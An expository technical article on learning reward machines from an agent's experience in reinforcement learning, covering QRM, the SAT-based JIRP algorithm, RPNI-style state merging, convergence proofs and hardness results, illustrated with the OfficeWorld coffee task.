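# Learning reward machines and task automata from an agent's experience

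## What a reward machine is and what it means to learn one

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies how a task is rewarded. It reads events as an agent acts, moves among a small number of internal states, and outputs a reward at every step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where a person writes the machine and gives it to the agent. By 2019, other groups were working on agents that learn the machine themselves.

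In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know p or r at first. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The process is called "Markov" because where the agent goes next and what it earns depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones.

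In many ordinary tasks, the reward depends on more than the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the robot's state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history. A learner that ignores this will settle on making coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort it takes to make. The formal model of such problems, the non-Markovian reward decision process, goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996.

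### The coffee task

Much of the research on reward machines uses a toy environment called OfficeWorld. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is a grid of 12 columns and 9 rows. The agent observes its position and moves up, down, left or right; if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Some cells hold a coffee machine (c), the mail (m), an office (o), a decoration that breaks if stepped on (∗), or one of four marked places, A to D. The coffee task is to reach c and then o without touching a decoration. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), breaking a decoration also ends the episode.

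Suppose the agent starts at (4,6), with coffee at (3,6) and the office at (4,4). If it steps left to the coffee, back to (4,6), and then down through (4,5) to the office, it earns 1. It earns nothing if it skips the coffee and walks straight down to the office. Both routes end with the same step, from (4,5) down to (4,4). A reward function r(s, a, s′) over positions has to give that step a single value, so it can't describe the task.

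### Labels, traces and the machine

A reward machine takes events as input rather than positions. The event vocabulary P is the fixed list of yes-or-no events that the machine can refer to, here {c, m, o, ∗, A, B, C, D}. A labelling function L takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns its label, which is the set of events true at that step. Stepping left from (4,6) to (3,6) gives the label {c}, and stepping onto blank floor gives the empty label {}. An event detector is the part of L that determines whether a single event is true. In a robot, it might be a sensor or a trained classifier. A labelled Markov decision process is a Markov decision process together with P, L and a reward that may depend on the whole history. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with the rewards or the final outcome.

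Parac and colleagues explicitly require the vocabulary to be rich enough that the labels preserve the history needed to determine the reward. If c were missing from P, a successful trip and an equally long trip to the office without coffee would produce identical labels but different rewards, and no machine of any size could reproduce both rewards.

Formally, a reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, δ, σ). U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in which every episode begins. The transition function δ takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state. The output function σ takes the same pair and returns the reward, a number. This is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and its input. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls it a simple reward machine, because the paper's general version outputs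 a reward function over environment steps instead of a number.

The machine for the coffee task has four states. In u₀ the agent has no coffee. The event c moves the machine to u₁ with reward 0, and the event ∗ moves it to a dead-end state. In u₁ the agent has coffee. The event o then moves the machine to the goal state with reward 1, and ∗ moves it to the dead end with reward 0. Any other label leaves the state unchanged and gives reward 0.

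The successful route above produces the labels {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, counting the blank label of the starting cell. The machine begins in u₀, stays there on {}, moves to u₁ on {c}, stays in u₁ for the two blank labels, and reaches the goal on {o}. Its outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. If the agent instead fetches the coffee and then steps on a decoration, the labels are {}, {c}, {}, {∗}. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and then to the dead end, and every output is 0. If the agent walks straight to the office, the labels are {}, {}, {o}. The machine never leaves u₀, so the episode is unfinished and the agent could still go back for the coffee.

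A complete definition must also cover labels that contain two events, and published versions of the coffee machine differ on these. If the agent has coffee and the label is {o, ∗}, the machine of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues accepts, while the one in the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues gives a reward only if no decoration was broken. In a grid where no cell holds both an office and a decoration, this label never occurs. The two machines therefore agree on every attainable label sequence, meaning every sequence the environment can produce, and no amount of experience in that grid could distinguish them.

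When the reward is either success or failure, a task automaton carries the same information as a reward machine. It only accepts or rejects traces, without outputting numerical rewards. The goal state becomes the accepting state, and the dead end becomes the rejecting state.

Finite memory limits what either kind of machine can express. A machine can handle sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a cell, since each new total would need its own state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that one state is enough for any Markovian reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks without a suitable labelling function. The two statements concern different definitions. The general machine can output a reward function that depends directly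 on position, whereas the simple machine receives only labels, so it can reward reaching a particular cell only if there is an event for that cell.

### Making the reward Markovian again

To predict the reward for a step down from (4,5), the agent needs to know both its position and that the machine is in u₁. If the agent treats the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state as its state, the reward depends only on the current step, and any standard learning algorithm applies. This makes the state space larger. With 108 grid cells and two machine states, u₀ and u₁, the agent must learn what to do in up to 216 situations. The machine state acts as a compact memory, and some methods use it this way in environments that the agent can only partly observe.

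The standard algorithm in this literature is Q-learning. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest value in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. When the same procedure runs on pairs of an environment state s and a reward machine state u, it fills a table Q(s, u, a), and each step of experience updates one entry.

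Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, gets more from each step. Once the agent has moved from s to s′ and seen the label ℓ = L(s, a, s′), the machine determines what would have followed from every machine state, including those the agent was not in. QRM therefore performs this update for every u in U:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ σ(u, ℓ) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, δ(u, ℓ), a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

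where the term with γ drops out if the episode would have ended. Take the agent that walks into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on pairs records that stepping down from (4,5) earns nothing in u₀. QRM records that too, and from the same step it raises the value of stepping down from (4,5) in u₁, where the move would have earned 1. By the time the agent first finds the coffee, it already has some idea of the way to the office.

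The extra updates are valid because the machine state does not affect the environment. The chance of landing in s′ is p(s′ | s, a) whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. QRM therefore keeps the usual guarantee that, with a table of values, it converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The 2020 paper presents the same idea as "counterfactual experiences", extra data that a designer can feed to other learning algorithms. With tables, the two versions behave identically.

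### When nobody supplies the machine

QRM assumes that the agent is given a correct reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that somebody has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) found the assumption unrealistic for many practical situations, where the stages of a task are implicit, and noted that even a known reward function can be awkward to encode as a machine. A programmer may have working reward code, or a simulator that returns a score, without having expressed either as states and transitions.

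In the basic learning problem, the agent sees labels and rewards, but it does not see U, δ or σ or know how many states there are. A machine is consistent if it reproduces the rewards or outcomes of every trace collected so far. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because a tree with a separate state for every sequence of labels seen so far will always fit the past traces, but such a tree predicts nothing new. Many learners therefore look for a minimal machine, which is a consistent machine with the fewest possible states. Xu and colleagues describe this as an Occam's razor strategy, and their proof that the learner eventually acts optimally depends on it.

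The agent runs QRM with its current reward machine, called the hypothesis machine, and compares the rewards it receives with those the machine predicts. If they differ, the trace is a counterexample. The agent stores it, infers a new machine that fits the stored traces, and resumes acting with the new machine.

Krug and Neider start their version of the loop from a machine with a single state. For the coffee task, suppose this machine always gives a reward of 0. The agent keeps this hypothesis until it happens to fetch coffee and then enter the office, where it receives a reward of 1 instead of 0. The smallest machine that fits this trace still has one state, and it gives 1 whenever the label is {o}. An agent acting on that hypothesis goes straight to the office and receives 0, which is its second counterexample. One state is no longer enough, because {o} has now produced a reward of 1 in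 one trace and 0 in another.

Two states are enough to fit both traces, but more than one two-state machine does so. The intended machine switches state on c. Another ignores c, switches state on every blank label, and gives a reward at the office only after an odd number of blank labels. It fits both traces because the successful one had three blank labels before the office and the failed one had two, and it is as small as the intended machine. It keeps fitting the agent's experience until the agent, on its way to the office without coffee, bumps into a wall on blank floor. The bump adds a third blank label, so the machine predicts a reward that the agent does not receive.

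An error is easier to catch when the hypothesis predicts too much reward than when it predicts too little, because the agent goes where it expects reward and finds the error there. If the hypothesis predicts too little, only random exploration will expose the error. QRM also carries a risk at this stage because it uses each experience to update every machine state. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the update for the current machine state uses the reward the agent received, but the updates for all the other states use rewards that the hypothesis predicts. A wrong machine therefore fills the other states' tables with wrong values until the next repair.

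### What the learner gets to see

How much of a task a learner can recover depends on its input. Xu and colleagues use labels and numerical rewards. They encode the search for a minimal machine as a logical formula and use a SAT solver to find an assignment that satisfies it. But rewards alone can leave out part of the task. If breaking a decoration ends the episode, nothing ever follows the label {∗}, so a machine without a dead-end state still reproduces every reward the agent will see. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also give their learner the outcome of each trace: goal reached, dead end, or incomplete. Their automaton must reject the dead-end traces, so it has to represent the prohibition on breaking decorations.

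A learner may also ask questions. L\*, a classical algorithm from automata theory, assumes a teacher who can say whether a given sequence belongs to the target set and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and who gives a counterexample if it is not. A reinforcement learning agent has no such teacher, so Gaon and Brafman let it find the answers itself, by trying to produce the sequence in question and by acting on the proposed automaton until its experience contradicts the automaton.

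Other methods don't need reliable labels. Krug and Neider point out that a user must write a labelling function for each environment, and that it must be general enough for many tasks but specific enough for the current one. Their machines instead test the raw environment state with formulas, such as inequalities on the agent's coordinates. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) replaces the labelling function with a neural network, and Parac and colleagues keep the event detectors but allow them to be wrong.

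The methods that need the least input learn from an expert's behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a machine from labels and the expert's actions, without observing any rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) does so without the labels too. Both methods rely on the fact that if an expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For example, an expert at (4,6) steps left without coffee but down with it.

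## Fitting the smallest machine to traces with a SAT solver (JIRP)

JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies) is a full algorithm for the loop of acting, finding counterexamples and repairing the machine, and it is proven to converge. Xu and colleagues released it in 2019 and published it at a conference on automated planning in 2020.

Between episodes, JIRP keeps a hypothesis machine, a table of Q-values for each of its states, and a set X of counterexamples. It discards the traces that the hypothesis predicted correctly, so a new machine can be wrong about a trace that the previous machine got right. If the agent produces that trace again, JIRP adds it to X.

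Whenever X grows, JIRP must find the smallest machine that fits it. Deciding whether k states are enough is NP-complete, so Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver for the search.

### Writing the search as a formula

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. For "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", it might return a = true and b = false. For "a and not a", it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. To apply a solver to another problem, you write a formula whose solutions correspond to solutions of that problem.

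Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, write out such a formula for reward machines. Five of the paper's six authors also worked on JIRP. For a fixed number of states k, the formula has three kinds of variable:

- move(u, ℓ, v) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state u to state v.
- pay(u, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads ℓ in state u. Only rewards that occur in the sample are candidates for r.
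- at(λ, u) is true if the machine is in state u after reading λ, where λ is the beginning of a stored trace. The empty beginning, ε, counts too.

Five constraints connect them:

1. For every state u and label ℓ, move(u, ℓ, v) is true for exactly one v.
2. For every state u and label ℓ, pay(u, ℓ, r) is true for exactly one r.
3. at(ε, u₀) is true, and at(ε, u) is false for every other state u.
4. If at(λ, u) and move(u, ℓ, v) are true, then at(λℓ, v) is true, for every λℓ that begins a stored trace.
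5. If at(λ, u) is true and the agent received r for the label ℓ that followed λ, then pay(u, ℓ, r) is true.

Constraints 1 and 2 ensure that the variables describe a deterministic machine. Constraints 3 to 5 run this machine over the sample and require its outputs to match the rewards. The move and pay variables that are true in a solution define the machine. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues extend the formula with advice from a language model and prove by induction on the length of λ that every solution gives a consistent machine.

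The formula grows quickly. A label is a set of events, so OfficeWorld's eight events give 2⁸ = 256 possible labels. A machine with four states then needs 4 × 256 × 4 = 4,096 move variables.

### A sample small enough to solve by hand

With blank labels omitted, one trace from the coffee task has c with reward 0, followed by o with reward 1. Another has o with reward 0.

With k = 1, the only state is u₀, so every label leads back to it. Constraints 3 and 4 make at(ε, u₀) and at(c, u₀) true. Constraint 5 then requires pay(u₀, o, 1) for the first trace and pay(u₀, o, 0) for the second. Constraint 2 allows only one of these, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

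With k = 2, there is also a state u₁. The traces still require pay(u₀, c, 0) and pay(u₀, o, 0). If c led back to u₀, the same contradiction would arise again, so move(u₀, c, u₁) must be true. The machine is then in u₁ when the first trace reaches the office, and constraint 5 requires pay(u₁, o, 1). No constraint conflicts with this, so a two-state machine exists.

The sample doesn't determine where o leads from u₀, where c leads from u₁, where o leads from u₁, or whether c gives a reward of 0 or 1 in u₁. Each has two options, so 16 two-state machines fit the sample, and the solver may return any of them. Some of the 16 give a reward of 1 for a second visit to the coffee machine. An agent acting on one of these reward machines would go back for more coffee, receive 0, and produce a third trace that rules out this reward.

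JIRP uses the same procedure in the general case. It builds the formula for k = 1, and if the solver finds no solution, it tries k = 2, then k = 3, and so on. Each failure proves that no machine of that size fits the sample, so the first success gives a minimal machine. As long as the same label sequence never earns two different rewards, the search must end, because a machine with one state for each prefix of a stored trace fits the sample.

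The approach suits small machines. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (2017), which uses a related type of solver to find minimal Mealy machines, reports that solving time grows rapidly with the number of states. *Regular Model Checking Revisited (Technical Report)* (2020) gives 10 to 20 states as the usual limit for SAT-based automata learning. Most tasks in the reward machine literature need fewer states, but the solver can still be slow on them. In an OfficeWorld task where the agent had to visit b, d, b again and then g, Neider and colleagues measured a median of 149 seconds of solver time per training run on a laptop, spread over about six inferences.

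### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, if every episode may last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the true reward machine.

The proof first shows that the hypothesis eventually stops changing. Each new hypothesis must fit all the old counterexamples and one more, so it never has fewer states than the one before and never repeats an earlier machine. It also never has more states than the true machine, because the true machine fits every sample and JIRP picks the smallest machine that does. Only finitely many machines have that many states or fewer, so JIRP can change its hypothesis only finitely many times.

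Suppose the final hypothesis disagreed with the true machine on some attainable label sequence. Then they would also disagree on a sequence short enough to fit into one episode. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, it would eventually produce that sequence, see the wrong prediction and replace the hypothesis, so the hypothesis would not have been final. The final hypothesis therefore correctly predicts every reward the agent can receive, and QRM's convergence guarantee applies once QRM starts using it.

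For the 108 cells of OfficeWorld and the four-state coffee machine, the required episode length is about 3 × 10³³ steps. A simulator running a billion steps per second would need around 10¹⁷ years to finish one episode. In practice, useful counterexamples are far shorter. For example, an agent that walks to the office without coffee finds one within a few steps.

The exponential comes from the proof technique, which tracks the set of all cells the agent could be in, given the labels so far, and 108 cells have 2¹⁰⁸ subsets. Without advice, the bound in Neider and colleagues' later paper is only |M| · (|A| + 1)², or 2,700 steps in the same example. A bound of this size is enough because the shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a combination of the agent's cell and the two machines' states. If it did, the agent could skip the steps in between and still reach the disagreement. The route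 therefore has no more steps than there are combinations. If the environment can produce every label sequence, the bound doesn't depend on the environment's size. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues show that, in this case, two different machines disagree on some sequence of at most |A₁| + |A₂| + 1 labels, which is nine for two machines of four states.

Even with the smaller bound, the theorem puts no limit on how many episodes JIRP needs. Suppose the agent picks a random action 10% of the time and has four actions to choose from. An action its policy does not favour then has a probability of 0.025, and a particular series of ten such actions has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. If a counterexample depends on such a series, the agent will not find it in any realistic amount of training.

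### Saving work between repairs

The basic algorithm calls the solver after every counterexample and then resets all Q-values. Xu and colleagues change both steps. With batching, JIRP collects counterexamples for N episodes and only then infers a new machine. This reduces solver calls, but the agent may act for up to N episodes on a machine that a counterexample has already contradicted.

The other change carries Q-values over from the old machine to the new one. JIRP compares every state of the old machine with every state of the new one. Two states are equivalent if, starting from them, the machines output the same rewards for every possible label sequence. Equivalent states have identical optimal Q-values, so JIRP copies the old state's Q-values to the new state. Suppose the old machine rewards getting coffee and then reaching the office, and a counterexample shows that the agent must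 collect the mail first. The new machine can still have a state equivalent to "has coffee, needs the office", and the agent then keeps what it has learned about getting from the coffee machine to the office.

The equivalence test is strict because it also covers label sequences that never occur. If the solver fills in an irrelevant transition differently the second time, the two states may fail the test, and JIRP then discards a table it could have kept. The convergence theorem still holds with both changes.

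### Merging states instead of solving a formula

The third change replaces the SAT solver. RPNI, short for regular positive and negative inference, is an algorithm that Oncina and García published in 1992 for automata that accept or reject. Xu and colleagues adapt it to reward machines under the name RPNI-RM. It begins with a large machine that fits the sample and makes it smaller step by step:

1. Build a tree with one state for every beginning of a stored trace. Each branch carries a label and the reward that the agent received for it.
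2. Go through the pairs of states in a fixed order and try to merge each pair into a single state.
3. If the merged state now has two transitions for the same label, merge their targets as well, and repeat until every label leads to only one state.
4. Check the result against the sample. If a reward no longer matches, undo the merge. Otherwise, keep it.
5. When no more merges are possible, send every missing transition to an extra state with a fixed, arbitrary output.

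*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) orders the states by the length of the sequence that leads to them, breaking ties alphabetically. For the two traces from the coffee task, the order is ε, c, o, co. RPNI-RM first tries to merge c with ε, but undoes the merge because the merged state would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 for o. It then merges o with ε successfully, so entering the office without coffee gives a reward of 0 and leaves the machine in its initial state. Merging co with ε also works, so delivering the coffee returns the machine to its initial state.

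Two states remain, as in the SAT solution, but neither trace contains a second visit to the coffee machine, so the transition for that visit is missing. RPNI-RM directs it to the extra state, which gives three states where two are enough. If the output there is 0, the reward machine predicts that an agent that visits the coffee machine twice will never receive a reward. The first trace in which an agent does this and then delivers the coffee is a counterexample.

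Neither of the two successful merges in this example needed step 3. With a third trace, o, c, o with rewards 0, 0, 1, merging o with ε would give the start state two transitions for c. RPNI-RM would then merge their targets and the states that follow them. A single merge can therefore extend to a whole branch of states, and the machine begins to predict rewards for sequences that are not in the traces.

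RPNI-RM runs in time polynomial in the number of labels in the sample, because the tree has at most one state per label, plus the root, and each operation takes little time. But the algorithm never reconsiders a merge it has kept, so an early merge that happens to fit can block better ones later. The order of merges therefore matters, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that RPNI leaves part of this order open and that variants such as evidence-driven state merging exist to settle it.

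The convergence theorem no longer holds with RPNI-RM. Its proof requires every hypothesis to be minimal, so that none is larger than the true machine. Without this bound, JIRP might never stop replacing its hypotheses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the policies usually still become optimal in practice. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) likewise notes that RPNI often produces small automata, though it isn't guaranteed to.

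### Three experiments

All the experiments in the 2019 version of the paper use RPNI, together with batching and transfer, so they test a variant of JIRP that the theorem does not cover. Xu and colleagues compare it with two baselines over ten runs each. The first is Q-learning on the environment state plus a list recording whether each event has happened so far. The second is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level controller chooses which event to bring about next and neural networks choose the individual moves.

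In the driving task, a car must get from A to B while obeying right-of-way rules. It must stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on an ordinary road, and must not stop on a priority road. After a period such as 100 time steps, it receives a reward of 1 if it has reached B without a violation, and 0 otherwise. The OfficeWorld experiment has four tasks. Two are to bring coffee to the office and to bring mail to the office. The other two are to visit places in a set order: office, coffee, office, mail; and coffee, office, coffee, front desk. The agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The Minecraft experiment uses a 21 × 21 grid with four crafting tasks. To make a bridge, for example, the agent must get wood, iron and wood again, and then use the factory.

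| Experiment | Episode length | New machine at most every | JIRP optimal within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 steps | 100 episodes | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| OfficeWorld | 1,000 steps | 30 episodes | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 steps | 30 episodes | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

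JIRP clearly performs best, but the baselines have handicaps unrelated to how fast they learn. The list of past events does not record order or repetition. After the car's first stop, the entry for stopping stays at yes, so at the next intersection the car cannot tell from the list whether it has already stopped there. Two of the four OfficeWorld tasks and two of the Minecraft tasks involve visiting the same place twice, and the list does not record the second visit. Neider and colleagues note that the hierarchical method may never find an optimal policy, even with the true reward machine.

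Neither baseline is QRM with a correct machine, so the results show that a learned machine is much better than an inadequate memory, but they do not measure how much training the agent spends on learning the machine. Xu and colleagues' poster for the 2020 version lists three baselines and again reports that JIRP outperforms all of them.

### The driving machine that JIRP learned

The true machine for the driving task has one state for a car on a priority road, one for a car on an ordinary road, and one for a car that has stopped at an intersection on an ordinary road. A fourth state records a violation, and the machine never leaves it. The machine enters this state if the car stops on a priority road, drives through an intersection on an ordinary road without stopping, or stops twice at the same one.

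In a typical run, JIRP ended with a different machine, though Xu and colleagues state that the two are equivalent on all attainable label sequences. The machines can differ because the streets rule out many label sequences. For example, one label means that the car stopped at an intersection and is now on a priority road. A car that stops stays where it is, so this label never occurs while the car is on an ordinary road. The reward machine still needs a transition for that case, just as the machine for the coffee task needs one for {o, ∗}.

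The difference does not affect the car, which receives the same rewards under either machine, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. But a person reading the learned machine to learn the traffic rules could be misled, because the diagram does not mark which transitions come from experience and which the algorithm filled in. The equivalence also depends on the map. If a new road made a new label sequence possible, the learned machine could predict the wrong reward for it.

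### When the smallest machine is too small

Neider and colleagues later tested JIRP with the SAT solver, as a special case of an algorithm that also accepts advice from a user. On the OfficeWorld task with four visits, JIRP reached an optimal policy after a median of 454,500 steps over 30 runs. This figure is not directly comparable to the 150,000 steps of the earlier experiment, which used a different task and inference method.

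The same version failed on a second task, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger at A and take them to B. The agent sees its own position but not whether the passenger is in the car. One event, "at B with the passenger", occurs exactly when the task is complete, so the smallest consistent machine outputs a reward of 1 when that event occurs. This machine predicts every reward correctly, so the agent never finds a counterexample and JIRP never infers another machine. But the machine does not record whether the taxi has picked up the passenger, so the agent cannot decide whether to drive to A or to B.

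The convergence theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the environment state contains everything needed to predict the next state. In the taxi task, the agent needs memory to predict the environment, not the reward, and JIRP adds states only to explain rewards. When a user advised the learner that a reward requires an earlier visit to A when no passenger was waiting, the solver had to include a state for that visit, and the agent reached the optimal reward.

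## What a finite set of traces can and cannot determine

A learner that looks for the smallest machine consistent with its traces can still fail to find the true one. Several machines of that size may fit the traces, in which case more traces reduce the ambiguity. The search may also take too long, in which case a faster solver helps. But if the environment can never produce a trace that distinguishes these machines, neither more traces nor a faster solver will identify the true one.

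### Sixteen machines for two traces

If c and o are the only labels in the coffee task and every reward is 0 or 1, a two-state machine has four combinations of state and label. Each combination has two possible next states and two possible rewards, which makes four choices, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such machines.

The two traces from the SAT example (c, o with rewards 0, 1, and o with reward 0) leave 16 of these, because they don't determine four entries, each with two options: where o leads from u₀, where c and o lead from u₁, and what reward c gives in u₁. Because u₀ is always the initial state, none of the 16 is a copy of another with the states renamed, so any two give different rewards on some sequence of labels.

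Three more traces are enough to settle the open entries:

| New trace | Rewards | What it settles | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| o, o | 0, 0 | o leads from u₀ back to u₀ | 8 |
| c, c, o | 0, 0, 1 | in u₁, c gives 0 and leads back to u₁ | 2 |
| c, o, o | 0, 1, 0 | o leads from u₁ to u₀ | 1 |

The last trace can occur only if the task continues after a delivery. If the episode ends at the delivery, two machines still fit the traces however long the agent trains, but they give the same output on every label sequence that can occur.

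Some traces rule out fewer machines than one might expect. If the agent visits the office without coffee, fetches coffee and returns, the trace is o, c, o with rewards 0, 0, 1. This leaves 10 of the 16 machines. In two of these, visiting the office without coffee moves the machine to u₁, so they predict a reward for leaving the office and coming back without coffee.

### Characteristic samples

The three traces in the table include the original two as prefixes, so they suffice on their own. Any learner that returns a smallest consistent machine must return the right one, and further correct traces cannot change its answer. The state-merging algorithm RPNI-RM also finds the right machine from these three traces. It merges o with ε and cc with c, and then co with ε, which leaves two states and no missing transition.

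A set of traces with this property is a characteristic sample. It is defined for a particular target and algorithm, and the algorithm returns a correct machine whenever the data include the sample and contain no errors. The idea belongs to the theory of identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold began in 1967. In this theory, a learner receives more and more data and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct hypothesis and never changes it. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) gives the stricter version now in use, due to Colin de la Higuera, in which the algorithm must run in polynomial time and each target must have a characteristic sample of polynomial size. Finite automata meet this standard.

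*Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) points out that, under this standard, arbitrarily large samples can still lead the algorithm to a wrong hypothesis. For example, repeating the original two traces ten thousand times leaves the same 16 machines consistent with the data. The agent also cannot check whether it has a characteristic sample, because that depends on the machine it is trying to find.

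One way to construct such a sample is to run a query learner such as L\*, which chooses the sequences it queries, and record the answers. *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm* (2021) shows that a passive learner can then reproduce the same run from the recorded data. But this requires someone who knows the answers, and an agent that only explores can't control which answers it gets.

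For state merging, *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives a condition on the traces called structure completeness. The traces must visit every machine state and use every transition. Whenever two beginnings of traces lead to different states, the traces must also contain evidence that the states differ. The three coffee traces fail this last requirement because nothing follows o, o to show that the machine is not in u₁. They still determine the machine, and Wu and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

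### Finding the smallest machine is NP-hard

Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most n states fits a finite set of data, which is why JIRP uses a SAT solver. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) that Gold's automata were Mealy machines, although later authors routinely cited him for automata that accept or reject. A Mealy machine can be smaller. For example, it needs only one state to recognise the sequences of 0s and 1s that end in 0, while an accepting automaton needs two. Lingg and colleagues found errors in two published adaptations of the proof and supplied a correct one.

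Reward machines are Mealy machines, so the mix-up does not affect them, but Gold's data still differ from an agent's. Gold's data contain only the last output for each sequence, whereas an agent sees a reward after every label. A 2020 proof by Chenyi Zhang shows that this extra information doesn't make the problem easy. The proof starts from graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether K colours are enough to colour a set of points so that any two points joined by a line have different colours.

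For reward machines, the construction turns every point and every line into a label. Each line between points i and j, with i < j, gives two traces. The first is the label for i followed by the label for the line, with rewards 0, 1. The second is the label for j followed by the same line label, with rewards 0, 0. Because the line label earns different rewards in the two traces, the labels for i and j must lead to different machine states. A machine with K states can therefore fit all the traces if and only if K colours are enough. A triangle, for example, gives six traces and needs three states.

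Zhang's proof uses a new label for every point and line. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete with only two labels and two outputs, even when the data consist of a single run. So an agent with one long episode and a complete record of its rewards can face a hard instance.

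Finding a machine that is only somewhat larger than the smallest one is also hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with at most m^c states, where m is the smallest possible number and c is any constant. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) strengthened this to a factor of nearly n, the size of the sample. A tree that stores every trace separately achieves a factor of about n, so in the worst case no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than memorising the data. Dumitru and colleagues extend Pitt and Warmuth's result to several runs with every output visible. They leave open whether a good approximation exists for a single run.

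These results depend on gaps in the data. If a sample contains every label sequence up to a sufficient length, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. But telling two four-state machines apart can require sequences of length seven, and with nine labels there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, sequences of that length.

### Prediction from random examples is hard too

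Predicting rewards without learning a small machine, or any machine, can also be infeasible. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed this in 1994 for a learner that receives random sequences and is told whether an unknown automaton accepts each one. In the worst case, doing even slightly better than guessing on new sequences is as hard as breaking the RSA encryption scheme. The result also covers learners whose hypothesis is not an automaton, including neural networks.

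Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, asked whether richer feedback would help. After every symbol, their learner finds out whether the sequence so far is acceptable and which next symbols could still lead to acceptance. The researchers had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that this feedback makes efficient learning possible, but they later found the argument incorrect and proved the opposite. Their proof adds states to a hard-to-learn automaton so that the feedback is identical for every sequence until the last step. Tasks with sparse rewards are similar. In the coffee task, every reward before the delivery is 0, so seeing a reward at each step adds little.

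Under an assumption about pseudorandom generators, Daniely and Vardi (2021) prove in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that automata remain hard to learn even when every sequence of a given length is equally likely.

### Machines of five to ten states

All these theorems describe how effort grows as the problem grows, so none proves that a particular ten-state machine is hard to find. The constructions with two labels also produce large machines. Dumitru and colleagues illustrate theirs with a graph of five points and six lines, for which their formula gives the automaton a limit of at least 228 states, far more than any task in the reward machine literature needs.

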